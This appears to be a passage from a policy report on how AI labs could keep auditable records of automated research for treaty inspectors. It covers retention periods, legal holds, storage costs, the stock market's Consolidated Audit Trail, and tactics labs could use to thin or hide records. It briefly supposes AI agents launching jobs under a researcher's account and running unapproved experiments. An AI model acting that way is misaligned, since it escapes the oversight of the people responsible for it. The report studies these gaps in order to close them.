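Every tool in this chapter protects a record only after the software stores it. If the scheduler logged JOB-50881 as launched by a person because the agent was using R-118's account, write-once storage would preserve the mistake, the tree would include it, and the receipt would prove that the lab had recorded it on 12 March. The lab could no longer change its version of events, which helps an inspector who finds conflicting evidence elsewhere, such as in the agent's transcript.

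A lab that controls the logger can also leave an event out. The hash covers only the entries in the tree, so a tree without JOB-50881 is just as valid as one with it. Certificate Transparency handles omissions because an outsider holds a receipt for each certificate and can ask why it is missing from the log, but nobody outside the lab holds a receipt for an internal experiment.

A lab could keep two logs, a complete one for its own use and an abridged one for inspectors, and deposit only the hashes of the abridged one. Staff who worked with the complete log could expose this, as could a cloud company or other witness whose receipt matched no entry in the abridged log. If several governments received deposits separately, they would have to compare them to check that the lab had not given them different logs.

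Evidence that an event is missing from the records has to come from a source the lab doesn't write, such as a chip count or a power meter. The on-chip logs and network taps that Baker and colleagues propose could eventually supply more of this evidence. Labs could add taps to chips already in use, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. On-chip logging may require labs to replace insecure chip models. Until these tools are available, inspectors would have to look for missing jobs in the chip-hours the lab can't explain.

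## How long should records be kept?

Write-once storage locks each record until a chosen expiry date. Existing and proposed rules set that date anywhere from six months to ten years or more away.

| Rule | Record | Minimum period | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | When the system writes the log |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Order memoranda, business messages | 3 years | When the broker makes the record |
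| IAEA's INFCIRC/153 | Nuclear accounting and operating records | 5 years | When the operator makes the record |
| EU code of practice | Files on a serious incident | 5 years | At the incident or the date of the file, whichever is later |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Materials behind an outside assessment | 5 years | After the assessment |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly audit report | 5 years | When the company stops deploying its frontier models |
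| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Blotters and ledgers | 6 years | When the broker makes the record |
| PCAOB's AS 1215 | Audit papers | 7 years | When the auditor releases the report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation, model descriptions, safety records | 10 years | When the product or model goes on the market |

The AI Act sets its shortest retention period for logs and its longest for descriptions, and both can apply to the same product. Inspectors of automated research would mostly need the logs.

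Few of these numbers came from a calculation that a treaty could reuse. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, suggests SEC and tax authority rules as reference points for AI but proposes no number of its own. The drafters of a research limit could instead work out the period from how inspections run.

### Working out a minimum period

A record has to last until the inspectors have finished with it. In the worst case, that takes the sum of three delays:

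retention period = longest likely delay before suspicion + interval between inspections + length of an inquiry

Suppose nobody suspects anything about the overnight experiment of 12 March 2027 for 18 months. In September 2028, a former employee reports that the lab's agents have been running experiments without approval. Inspectors visit once a year and have just left, so they return in September 2029. Their inquiry takes another year, so they need the records until September 2030, which is 18 + 12 + 12 = 42 months after the experiment.

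If the lab had to keep its logs for only six months, it could have deleted them in September 2027, a year before the employee came forward. Under the three-year rule for brokers' order memoranda, it could have deleted them in March 2030, halfway through the inquiry. The five-year rule in nuclear law would have preserved them through the end of the inquiry, with 18 months to spare.

The 18-month delay is the least certain of the three numbers. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident, even though it was searching its own files and had no reason to hide anything. A concealed breach would probably take longer to discover. Known cases will also understate how long discovery can take, because a breach is much less likely to be discovered after the lab has deleted the evidence. A treaty should therefore start with a long retention period and shorten it only if suspicions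 turn out to arise sooner than assumed.

The other two numbers depend on the inspectors' powers. If inspectors could arrive within days of a report, the retention period could fall to about 30 months. If a lab also stopped all deletion on the day they arrived, 18 months might be enough, but that would leave no margin for a technical failure like JPMorgan's.

### Different periods for different records

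A single period of 42 months would be too short for a lab's ledgers and wasteful for most of its model files.

| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, job ledger, approvals and the core fields of the other records | 10 years, or as long as a limit depends on them | They are small, reveal little about methods and show slow trends |
| Agent transcripts, and the code, data and settings of each job | 42 months | Inspectors need them to judge purpose and re-run jobs, but they are bulky and full of secrets |
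| Final weights of models that agents used for research | 42 months after the last use | Inspectors can test what the model was able to do |
| Other weights and checkpoints | 42 months for a random selection | A sample is enough for re-running |

Labs should keep ledgers longer than any other record because a shortfall can grow over several years, as it did at the nuclear plant. If a lab's unexplained chip-hours rose slightly every year, no single month's balance would look suspicious. If a limit is based on an earlier year's computing, the lab also needs to keep that year's ledger for as long as the limit applies.

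For weights, Audit AI, a company that commented on NTIA's inquiry, proposed a useful minimum of keeping whatever is needed to train the model again, including the dataset, architecture, settings, training schedule and random seed. Repeating the overnight experiment would take 3,072 chip-hours, so the lab could keep these items and delete the weights of MOD-2207. Repeated runs on AI chips can differ slightly, so inspectors would compare test scores rather than expect identical weights.

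Nobody will repeat a training run that took months, so inspectors need some of its checkpoints. If the lab chose which ones to keep, it could keep only the harmless ones. Instead, the lab could deposit hashes of all its checkpoints when the run ends, and the inspectorate could then publish a random number that determines which neighbouring pairs the lab must keep. With 1,000 checkpoints and 20 pairs, the lab could delete at least 96% of them. If 10% of the steps between checkpoints were false, the 20 pairs would have an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

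### Event or retirement?

The retention period for a computing job's records has an obvious start date. The start date for a model's records is harder to choose, because a lab may use the model for years and train other models from it. The researcher's agent ran on MOD-0041, which the lab created on 20 January 2027. If the retention period started then, in July 2030 the lab could delete its records of how it made the model, even if agents were still running on it.

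NTIA agreed with commenters that developers should keep documentation while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years, and a group of music organisations at least seven. This approach has the advantage of covering models that AI labs never put on the market, which the EU's ten-year rule may miss.

However, a lab could declare a model retired while its agents continued to use it. To avoid relying on such declarations, the treaty could define retirement as the date of the last job in the ledger that ran the model or trained another model from it. If that job took place on 30 June 2029, the 42 months would end in December 2032. The retention period for job records and transcripts could still start at the event they record, because they are useful whether or not anyone still runs the model.

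### Stopping deletion when an inquiry opens

A *hold* suspends deletion, even of records whose retention period is about to end. American courts already expect companies to place their own records on hold. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) cites a 2003 ruling that a company facing a lawsuit must stop routinely destroying documents and preserve the relevant ones.

Under a treaty, the inspectorate could start the hold with a written notice naming the systems and dates it covers. The lab would have a day to confirm that it had switched off deletion in each system, using a dummy record as proof. If the notice named only JOB-50881, the lab would learn what the inspectors suspected, so it would be better for the notice to cover a whole quarter. The hold would last until the inspectorate lifted it.

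The lab should also have to start a hold itself as soon as its managers learn of a possible breach. Otherwise it could keep deleting records until the notice arrived, much as Andersen did.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has already tested a broad requirement to preserve an AI company's logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the paper's articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI's policy was to erase chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. The Times and other publishers wanted those chats as evidence.

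In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of chats. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

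According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who connected their own software to its models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose requests OpenAI never stored.

In June, OpenAI (2025) formally objected, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers had no evidence that the deleted ones were any different. It said compliance would take months of engineering time and break promises to people who had confided details of their health, money and relationships, and to businesses that had shared trade secrets.

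Wang had already questioned the assumption that deleted chats resemble the rest. Her example was a user who found a way around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. An inspectorate would have more reason to worry, because the lab under investigation would itself choose what to delete.

The two sides agreed to end the order. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue saving the logs of accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed.

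The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In July 2026, The New York Times and the other publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had continued to delete logs. They said it had to replace over a million conversations, 5% of an agreed sample of 20 million, because it had deleted the originals. They also alleged that it had made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI denied violating the order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the sanctions by early December.

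The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began and covered only future deletions. A treaty could avoid that delay by making the hold automatic, and it should require labs to keep the records searchable as well as intact. Judging by this case, an inquiry may also take longer than one year. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that almost three years after the lawsuit began, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

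### Reasons to delete

Data protection law limits how long records can be kept. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep data that identifies people only for as long as they need it for their purpose, and often gives people a right to have it erased. Organisations can keep data that EU or member state law requires them to keep, but an American law or court order does not qualify for this exception. If a treaty required labs in Europe to retain such data, a European law would therefore have to require it too.

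Research records identify far fewer people than chat logs do, and most of them are the lab's own staff. The sample records use the code R-118 in place of the researcher's name, and the lab could keep the list of names separately under tighter access. Removing personal details afterwards is harder than using codes from the start. In the copyright case, OpenAI's software made 19 billion redactions in the sample of chats, and Wang called the result "unusable", according to the publishers' motion. She still accepted the principle of sharing chats without names. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had removed identifying details and a court order protected the data.

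Labs could keep their data-retention promises to customers under a limit on automated research. The job ledger needs to record the chip-hours spent answering requests, but not the conversations. Inspectors who want to rerun a sample of requests could do so on the premises while the model is running, then discard the sample. But the lab's own agents should never run under a zero-retention setting, because inspectors need their transcripts as evidence.

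The risk of theft is harder to resolve. Forty-two months of agent transcripts would contain most of the training methods a lab's agents had found, including those that failed. A thief who copied them could skip much of the research that the treaty was meant to slow. Stored weights are also worth stealing. The treaty should therefore set a maximum as well as a minimum retention period for transcripts and weights, with an exception for holds. If the lab encrypts each month's transcripts with a separate key, it can destroy that key at the end of the period to make every copy unreadable.

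### Records from before an agreement

Governments could require labs to keep records that already exist when an agreement takes effect. But punishing labs for earlier deletions that were legal at the time would be unfair and, in many countries, unlawful. Nuclear safeguards mostly avoid this problem because a state's first report is an opening inventory, not a history. A research limit based on the previous year's computing would initially depend on records from before the agreement.

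Old logs could disappear if a government announces a record-keeping rule months before it takes effect. If it said in January that labs must keep their logs starting in July, a lab with something to hide would have six months to erase the old ones. A lab could also lose them unintentionally if its software deletes logs after 90 days.

Setting two dates would be safer. A ban on deleting existing research logs would take effect as soon as it was announced, much as Wang's order applied from the day she signed it. The duty to record new fields, such as who or what launched each job, could start several months later to give labs time to change their software.

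A legislature can't easily act by surprise, since its bills are public for months before they pass. A regulator with emergency powers could impose the ban first, if it has the authority. Alternatively, the bill could give any lab without logs for the baseline year the lowest baseline that invoices, meter readings and other outside evidence support. Labs would then have a reason to keep their logs from the day the bill appeared. They would also have a reason to exaggerate their past use of computing, so they should deposit hashes of the logs at the same time.

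Governments negotiating a treaty could agree on the deletion ban before they discuss any limits. The ban should lapse after a fixed time, such as two years, if the talks fail. Wang's order had no end date, and OpenAI complained publicly that it had to keep its users' data "indefinitely".

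## What would the record-keeping cost?

A lab would have to pay for storage, for software to write the records, and for staff time to fill in the fields that software can't. The duty might also slow research and give thieves more to steal. Storage is the easiest cost to estimate, and for text it is very small.

### Storing the text

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working at any one time gives a sense of scale. Suppose each agent adds two million tokens a day to its transcripts, and each token takes up four bytes:

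30,000 × 2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 240 GB a day, or about 88 TB a year

After 42 months, the lab would hold about 307 TB and would delete as much as it added. In recent years, large cloud companies have charged roughly $20 a month per terabyte for storage that customers can read at once, and about $1 for archives that take hours to open. At the higher price, the lab would pay about $74,000 a year, or $147,000 with a second copy.

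The two-million-token figure is the weakest part of this estimate. If Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, the average transcript would be only 4,200 to 8,400 tokens, which seems short for agents that may work for hours. With 100 million transcripts a week of 50,000 tokens each, the lab would add about 1 PB (1,000 TB) a year, and storing two copies of 42 months of text would cost about $1.7 million a year. To keep costs at these levels, the logging software also has to save each passage only once. An agent rereads much of its session at every step, so a log of everything the model reads could store the same text dozens of times.

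The core fields take up very little storage. The serial numbers of 512 chips fit into about 10 KB. A lab that ran 4,000 experiments a quarter and kept six records of that size for each would accumulate less than 10 GB in ten years.

### Storing the weights

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. If a lab saved a copy every hour during a 90-day training run, it would have 2,160 copies, or about 4.3 PB. That is 49 times as much data as a year of agent text.

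Copies that inspectors could use to resume training are larger still, because continuing the run exactly requires the running averages that training software keeps for every parameter. The table is based on the assumption that these averages triple the size of each copy, and on a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the lab keeps | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 42 months of agent text | 307 TB | $74,000 |
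| Hourly weights from one 90-day run | 4,320 TB | $1.0 million |
| The same, with the running averages | 12,960 TB | $3.1 million |
| 20 random pairs of neighbouring copies, with the averages | 240 TB | $58,000 |

Random selection therefore makes the weights cheaper to keep than the text. But if the inspectorate drew the pairs only at the end of the run, the lab would have to hold all 13 PB until then. With weekly draws, it would never need to hold much more than 1 PB.

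Even storing every copy, at 13 PB, would add only about 0.2% to the example lab's computing costs. Its 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours a month, which cost $144 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

### A shared format for the American stock market

The best evidence on the cost of a compulsory format that many firms share, which disk prices predict poorly, comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the central database of American stock and options orders. The SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes (CNA, *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*).

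When a customer's order goes from one broker to another and then to an exchange, each firm reports what it did under its own identifier, and the CAT's software joins these identifiers into a single history, from the customer's request to the trade or cancellation. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators previously had to assemble such histories from separate sources, which was slow and error-prone. Some sources had no field in common, so nobody could match their entries reliably. Inspectors would face the same problem if each lab kept records of jobs, agent sessions and approvals in unconnected systems.

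A treaty on AI research could not wait as long as the CAT took to build. The SEC proposed it in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024. In 2020, the SEC had set four deadlines and reduced the costs that the exchanges could recover from brokers if they missed them, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains. Law Street Media's *“CAT” Up a Tree*, a 2024 trade press article, cites estimates that the project had cost $500 million to $1 billion by then.

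Running the database also cost several times what the SEC had expected.

| Estimate or budget | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate when it approved the plan in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $249 million |
| Budget for 2025, as revised that November | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | $156 million |
| Budget for 2026, as revised in March | $147 million |

The SEC (2026) attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading. The forecast in the 2016 plan was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Much of the growth came from machines. The SEC counted 8.8 billion price quotes for options on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. A forecast of how many records AI agents will produce in eight years could be just as wrong, so a treaty shouldn't set a lab's storage budget in advance.

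Cloud hosting cost $136 million for 109 trillion events in 2022 and $135 million for 154 trillion in 2024, so the cost per million events fell from $1.25 to $0.88. At the 2024 rate, a lab whose agents produced 100 million transcripts a week, with 100 actions each, would pay about $460,000 a year to process and store a log entry for every action.

### What the money went on

The *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) of CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges own the database, shows that much of the cost has little to do with storage. Of the $147 million, $77.5 million goes to cloud hosting, $50.3 million to fixed operating fees and $8.9 million to lawyers. The legal bill is about 60 times the $147,000 that storing two copies of a lab's agent text might cost.

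Changing the format also costs money. The budget sets aside $3.45 million for two possible change requests, one apparently to prepare for markets that open 23 hours a day. A lab would face similar work whenever the schema changed, which is a reason to keep the number of required fields small.

Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* estimates that the cuts to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that the SEC approved in March 2026 save $55–73 million a year. The largest saving, $23.5–32 million, comes from letting the operator delete data older than three years and some options quotes after six months. Another $12.5–17 million comes from no longer reprocessing records that arrive late. The operator also closed an online search tool that regulators seldom used. Corrections would probably be costly for a lab too, because someone has to redo the calculation when a record arrives after the balance has closed.

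Savings for the central operator can raise costs for the firms that report to it. CAT LLC first developed a plan to save $70–90 million a year, but industry representatives objected that parts of it would impose compliance costs on brokers, and CAT LLC did not submit it. The budgets above exclude what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

The CAT is a pessimistic guide to what record-keeping would cost a lab, because it collects data from 29 exchanges and self-regulatory bodies and from their member brokers, then links it all in one place. Only a few labs would keep records, and those records would stay on the labs' own premises. But the CAT's early cost estimates are still relevant to any claim that a common format will be cheap.

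### Who pays, and whose names

The dispute over who should pay for the CAT lasted longer than its construction. In 2023 the SEC approved fees based on the number of shares traded, split among the exchanges and the buyer's and seller's brokers. A federal appeals court struck the order down in July 2025, finding that the SEC had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their own share on to brokers and had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. According to the SEC, the court did not object to the formula.

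In November 2025 CAT LLC stopped sending invoices until further notice. Its 2026 budget relies mostly on reserves, which fall from $155.4 million to $23.5 million over the year. The SEC approved new fees in March 2026, but only until March 2028, and their opponents went back to court within days.

Personal data caused a separate dispute. The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring the exchanges to collect the most sensitive items, and in 2025 it did the same for the names and addresses of Americans. A January 2026 amendment, expected to save $7–9 million a year, made these changes permanent and allowed names already in the database to be deleted. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers through an anonymous identifier, but they have to ask the broker who the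 customer is.

Such a division would suit AI labs, whose records could identify researchers by codes such as R-118. The drawback is that the SEC still has to request customers' details through an older system that the CAT might otherwise have replaced.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on to brokers and their customers. Firms would report substantially the same information as now, and the SEC expects they could keep the same format. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan to which the SEC's current chairman contributed, had called for abolishing the CAT. FINRA (2026) defended the CAT's value to regulators. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' association SIFMA,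 a critic of the system's costs and data risks, urged the SEC to take it over.

The format has thus outlasted two funding models, a court defeat and a campaign for abolition. A government drafting rules for labs could avoid much of this trouble by deciding at the start who pays. The simplest arrangement would be for each lab to pay for its own records and governments to pay for the inspectorate.

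### Official estimates of the burden on firms

Governments have estimated the cost of several narrower duties. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and on their large computing clusters. It estimated the burden at about 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year.

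By comparison, a very large developer under the proposed FRONTIER Act is one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Reporting by the whole industry would have cost 0.03% of that annual amount. The estimate covered only reporting, not keeping job ledgers or transcripts. The reporting proposal rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it never became a final rule.

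When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The first sum is about 4% of the system's value and covers all the requirements, including testing and human oversight as well as logs. These figures are of little use for estimating frontier labs' costs, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

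The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms to the 2022 change in storage rules, gives no cost figure. The amendment added the audit-trail option and ended the requirement that brokers notify an examiner before adopting electronic storage. This suggests that rules can become cheaper to follow once regulators know which parts they use.

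### Engineers, staff and slower research

Staff would probably cost a lab more than storage. The lab would need people to connect its scheduler, code store and agent platform to the schema, test the logging after every software change, and explain the records to inspectors. If this took 30 people at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $15 million a year, or about 0.5% of a very large developer's AI spending. The SEC's cost estimate for the CAT was more than four times too low, but a similar error here would still bring the cost to only about 2%.

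For smaller labs, the same team would be a serious expense. A developer that spent $1 billion over three years, the threshold for a "large" developer in the FRONTIER Act, would spend 4.5% of its AI budget on the team.

Software can fill in nearly all the fields without slowing anyone down, but some need a person. If researchers spent four minutes on each of 4,000 experiments a quarter, that would take 267 hours, or roughly half of one person's working time that quarter. Longer written explanations would take much more time, which is a good reason to ask for them only when an agent's results change what the lab does next.

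A lab may attribute the effects of a limit to the record-keeping. If a treaty required prior approval, the overnight experiment would have waited from 2:10 until the researcher opened the request at 9:01. That delay would be a far greater burden than any log, but the approval rule would cause it. A duty only to record who launched the job would let the agent start at 2:10 as before. Governments that want records before they have agreed on any limits could make this distinction clear to labs.

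### Secrets in one place

Text that is cheap to store is also easy to steal. A year of agent transcripts, at 88 TB, would fit on four large hard disks, and a thief could copy it in about 20 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A lab that now deletes its transcripts after 90 days would have about 22 TB to lose. If it kept them for 42 months, it would have 14 times as much to lose, though many of the methods in the older transcripts would be out of date.

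The danger would be greatest if an inspectorate collected several labs' records in its own database, as the CAT does with orders. One break-in would then expose every lab's methods, which would make the database an obvious target for intelligence services. Labs would also have good reason to suspect that a rival's government could read their files. The CAT's critics raised the same objection about investors' data, and the SEC responded mainly by removing personal data from the database. The SEC's November proposal would also limit use of the data to authorised staff with a regulatory purpose.

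Labs could avoid this by sending the inspectorate only declarations, core fields and hashes, and keeping everything else on the premises. A theft from the inspectorate would then reveal how much computing a lab used and when, but little about how its methods work. The labs' objection about theft is also weaker because they already keep much of this material for their own purposes. In August 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts that no law required it to keep.

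Storing records locally does not stop inspectors from remembering what they read. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators working inside the companies could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two labs at once. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

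A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Inspectors of automated research would constantly face this problem, because the passage that shows whether a job was restricted research may also describe one of the lab's most valuable discoveries. With core fields, inspectors would have to read fewer such passages, but they would still have to read some. A treaty could let them do so only on site and only after finding a reason in the ledger, and could bar them from working for another lab for some years afterwards.

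### Limiting the duty to a few labs

Labs also object that records will slow them down while competitors elsewhere carry on. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to make developers adopt security standards, drawing on seven American regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Of the four, government-enforced standards would give the most protection and place the heaviest burden on industry.

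Their study is about security, but its principle that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's risk and capacity also suits record-keeping. The full schema could apply only to the few labs with the most computing power, for which $15 million is a negligible expense. Smaller developers could keep their existing job logs and agent transcripts for the same period, without converting them to the common format.

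The threshold should depend on chips rather than revenue. A lab with little income may still control enough computing to automate a great deal of research, and a company could avoid a revenue threshold by moving its agents into a subsidiary that sells nothing. The lighter duty should also apply to cloud companies, which already meter the chip-hours they rent out. Inspectors could use their logs to see when a small developer had grown large enough for the full rules to apply.

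## How could a lab keep its records thin, and what would counter that?

Storage is so cheap that cost would rarely explain a large lab's thin records. But a lab can replace researchers' names with codes, delete users' chats on schedule or choose not to log every keystroke without losing anything that inspectors of automated research need.

*Strategic thinness* means meeting the formal requirements of a record-keeping duty while leaving out the information someone would need to check compliance. For example, a lab could enter one word in the purpose field, list every job in the ledger and keep the records for the legally required period, but still leave nobody able to tell whether AI agents did the research.

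A lab can delete records to save money and effort or to evade inspectors, and the timing may suggest which. A lab that wrote its deletion rule years ago and applies it to all files alike has a better excuse than one that shortened its retention period when treaty talks began. Another clue is whether the lab keeps fuller records for itself. If its finance team tracks computing by project while the inspection ledger shows only "research", saving effort can't be the reason. But motive is hard to prove, as Arthur Andersen's prosecutors found, so the best countermeasures don't depend on proving it.

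| Route | In the overnight experiment | Main counter |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded channels | Staff discuss the result in disappearing messages | Duty to write down certain decisions |
| Short default deletion | The agent's transcript vanishes after 24 hours | Minimum retention period, and a presumption against the lab if records are missing |
| Vague purpose fields | The purpose is "general development" | Fixed list of purposes, tested by re-running jobs |
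| Splitting work | The experiment becomes four jobs, each too small to need approval | Adding up related jobs |
| Affiliates and contractors | A company outside the rules launches the job | Duties that follow the work |
| Legal privilege | The lab's lawyers commission the evaluation | Access to logs and facts whatever lawyers did with them |
| Heavy redaction | Inspectors get the evaluation without its scores | Neutral review of each redaction |

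### Messages outside the official channels

American financial regulators have run the largest campaign against unrecorded business communication. Brokers must keep business messages, but many of their staff sent them by WhatsApp, text message and personal email, which the firms didn't save. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that this had happened at all levels of the firm. The offenders included managing directors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, then pursued other firms.

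| Date | Regulator | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 | $710 million |
| August 2023 | SEC | 11 | $289 million |
| August 2023 | CFTC | 4 | $260 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63 million |

These rounds of fines alone came to about $3 billion. Banks responded by buying software that archives WhatsApp messages, and Morgan Stanley reportedly docked some employees' pay. It is harder to know whether staff now talk differently, because regulators can't count messages that nobody saved. The fines were small compared with the banks' profits. JPMorgan earned $48.3 billion in 2021, so its $200 million penalty equaled about a day and a half of profit.

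The SEC went easier on firms that came forward. In September 2024 it charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no fine, because the bank had reported itself and fixed the problem. Two of the five commissioners used that case to argue that the SEC was demanding a perfection no firm could reach. The January 2025 round of charges came a week before the change of administration, and no round of similar size seems to have followed. A limit on automated research would have to outlast several governments, so it shouldn't depend on how keen one regulator is.

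Banning private channels is a weak counter, because nobody can watch every phone. American federal officials who use a personal account for official business must send a copy of the message to their official account within 20 days. In March 2025 senior officials nevertheless discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group whose messages were set to disappear. A stronger rule would make a decision invalid until someone records it. Staff could still talk about an experiment anywhere, but the scheduler wouldn't start it without a written approval.

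At least one AI lab already polices private channels when its own secrets are at stake. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff had found that some of them used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for the firings. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and all three deny leaking secrets.

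OpenAI seems to have left little on paper. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company gave him its reasons for firing him only verbally. A duty to create records could cover decisions like this one, since an inspectorate would want to know why a lab had fired the people who dealt with outside investigators.

### Google's 24-hour chats

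For years, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. After the games company Epic sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant evidence but let each decide which chats to save. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. By then, Google had begun automatically saving the chats of staff under a legal hold.

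At the trial that December, Donato told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. This is an *adverse inference*, a conclusion that missing evidence was unfavourable to whoever lost it. The jury found for Epic, but jurors give no reasons, so nobody knows how much the inference mattered.

Two other judges criticised the same practice without penalising Google for it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, declined to punish the deletions but warned that a company that leaves it to employees to preserve evidence does so at its own peril. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, ruling on Google's advertising technology, thought the company's conduct might well deserve a sanction, but she had already found it liable on other evidence and didn't need the inference.

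Adverse inference, the presumption that missing evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, has most effect when the other evidence doesn't settle the case. Since 2015, US federal judges in civil cases can tell a jury to presume this about lost electronic evidence only if they find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. An inspectorate could rarely prove that intent, which is another reason for a treaty to count missing records against a lab whatever its intent, unless the loss is proven accidental.

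The inference also requires knowing that records are missing. Epic knew that Google's employees had been chatting, but inspectors would know that a lab's records were missing only if a chip-hour balance or a link from another record exposed the gap.

### Careful words and copied lawyers

Google also trained its staff to choose words that would look harmless in court and to avoid terms such as "market share". Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid a paper trail. A lab could similarly avoid the term "automated research" and describe each experiment as "stability work".

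A lab could describe its jobs in vague terms. Fixed codes limit this more than free text does, as they do in nuclear reports, but most lists of codes end with "other". The inspectorate could cap that category, for example at 2% of chip-hours, and require an explanation for anything above the cap. It would still have to re-run some jobs and read their source code, because a lab can choose the wrong category as easily as a vague word.

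Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. It is harder to limit because a lab must be able to ask its lawyers whether an experiment breaks the rules without inspectors reading the question. But Judges Mehta and Brinkema both noted evidence that Google employees had copied lawyers into ordinary business messages to keep the messages secret.

Existing law partly counters this use of attorney-client privilege. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the entry for the overnight experiment would stay open to inspection even if the lab sent a copy to its lawyers. Reports that lawyers commission after an incident are less clear-cut. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired a security firm to investigate, and the bank tried to withhold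 the firm's report. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Inspectors could likewise ask whether a lab would have needed a similar evaluation anyway.

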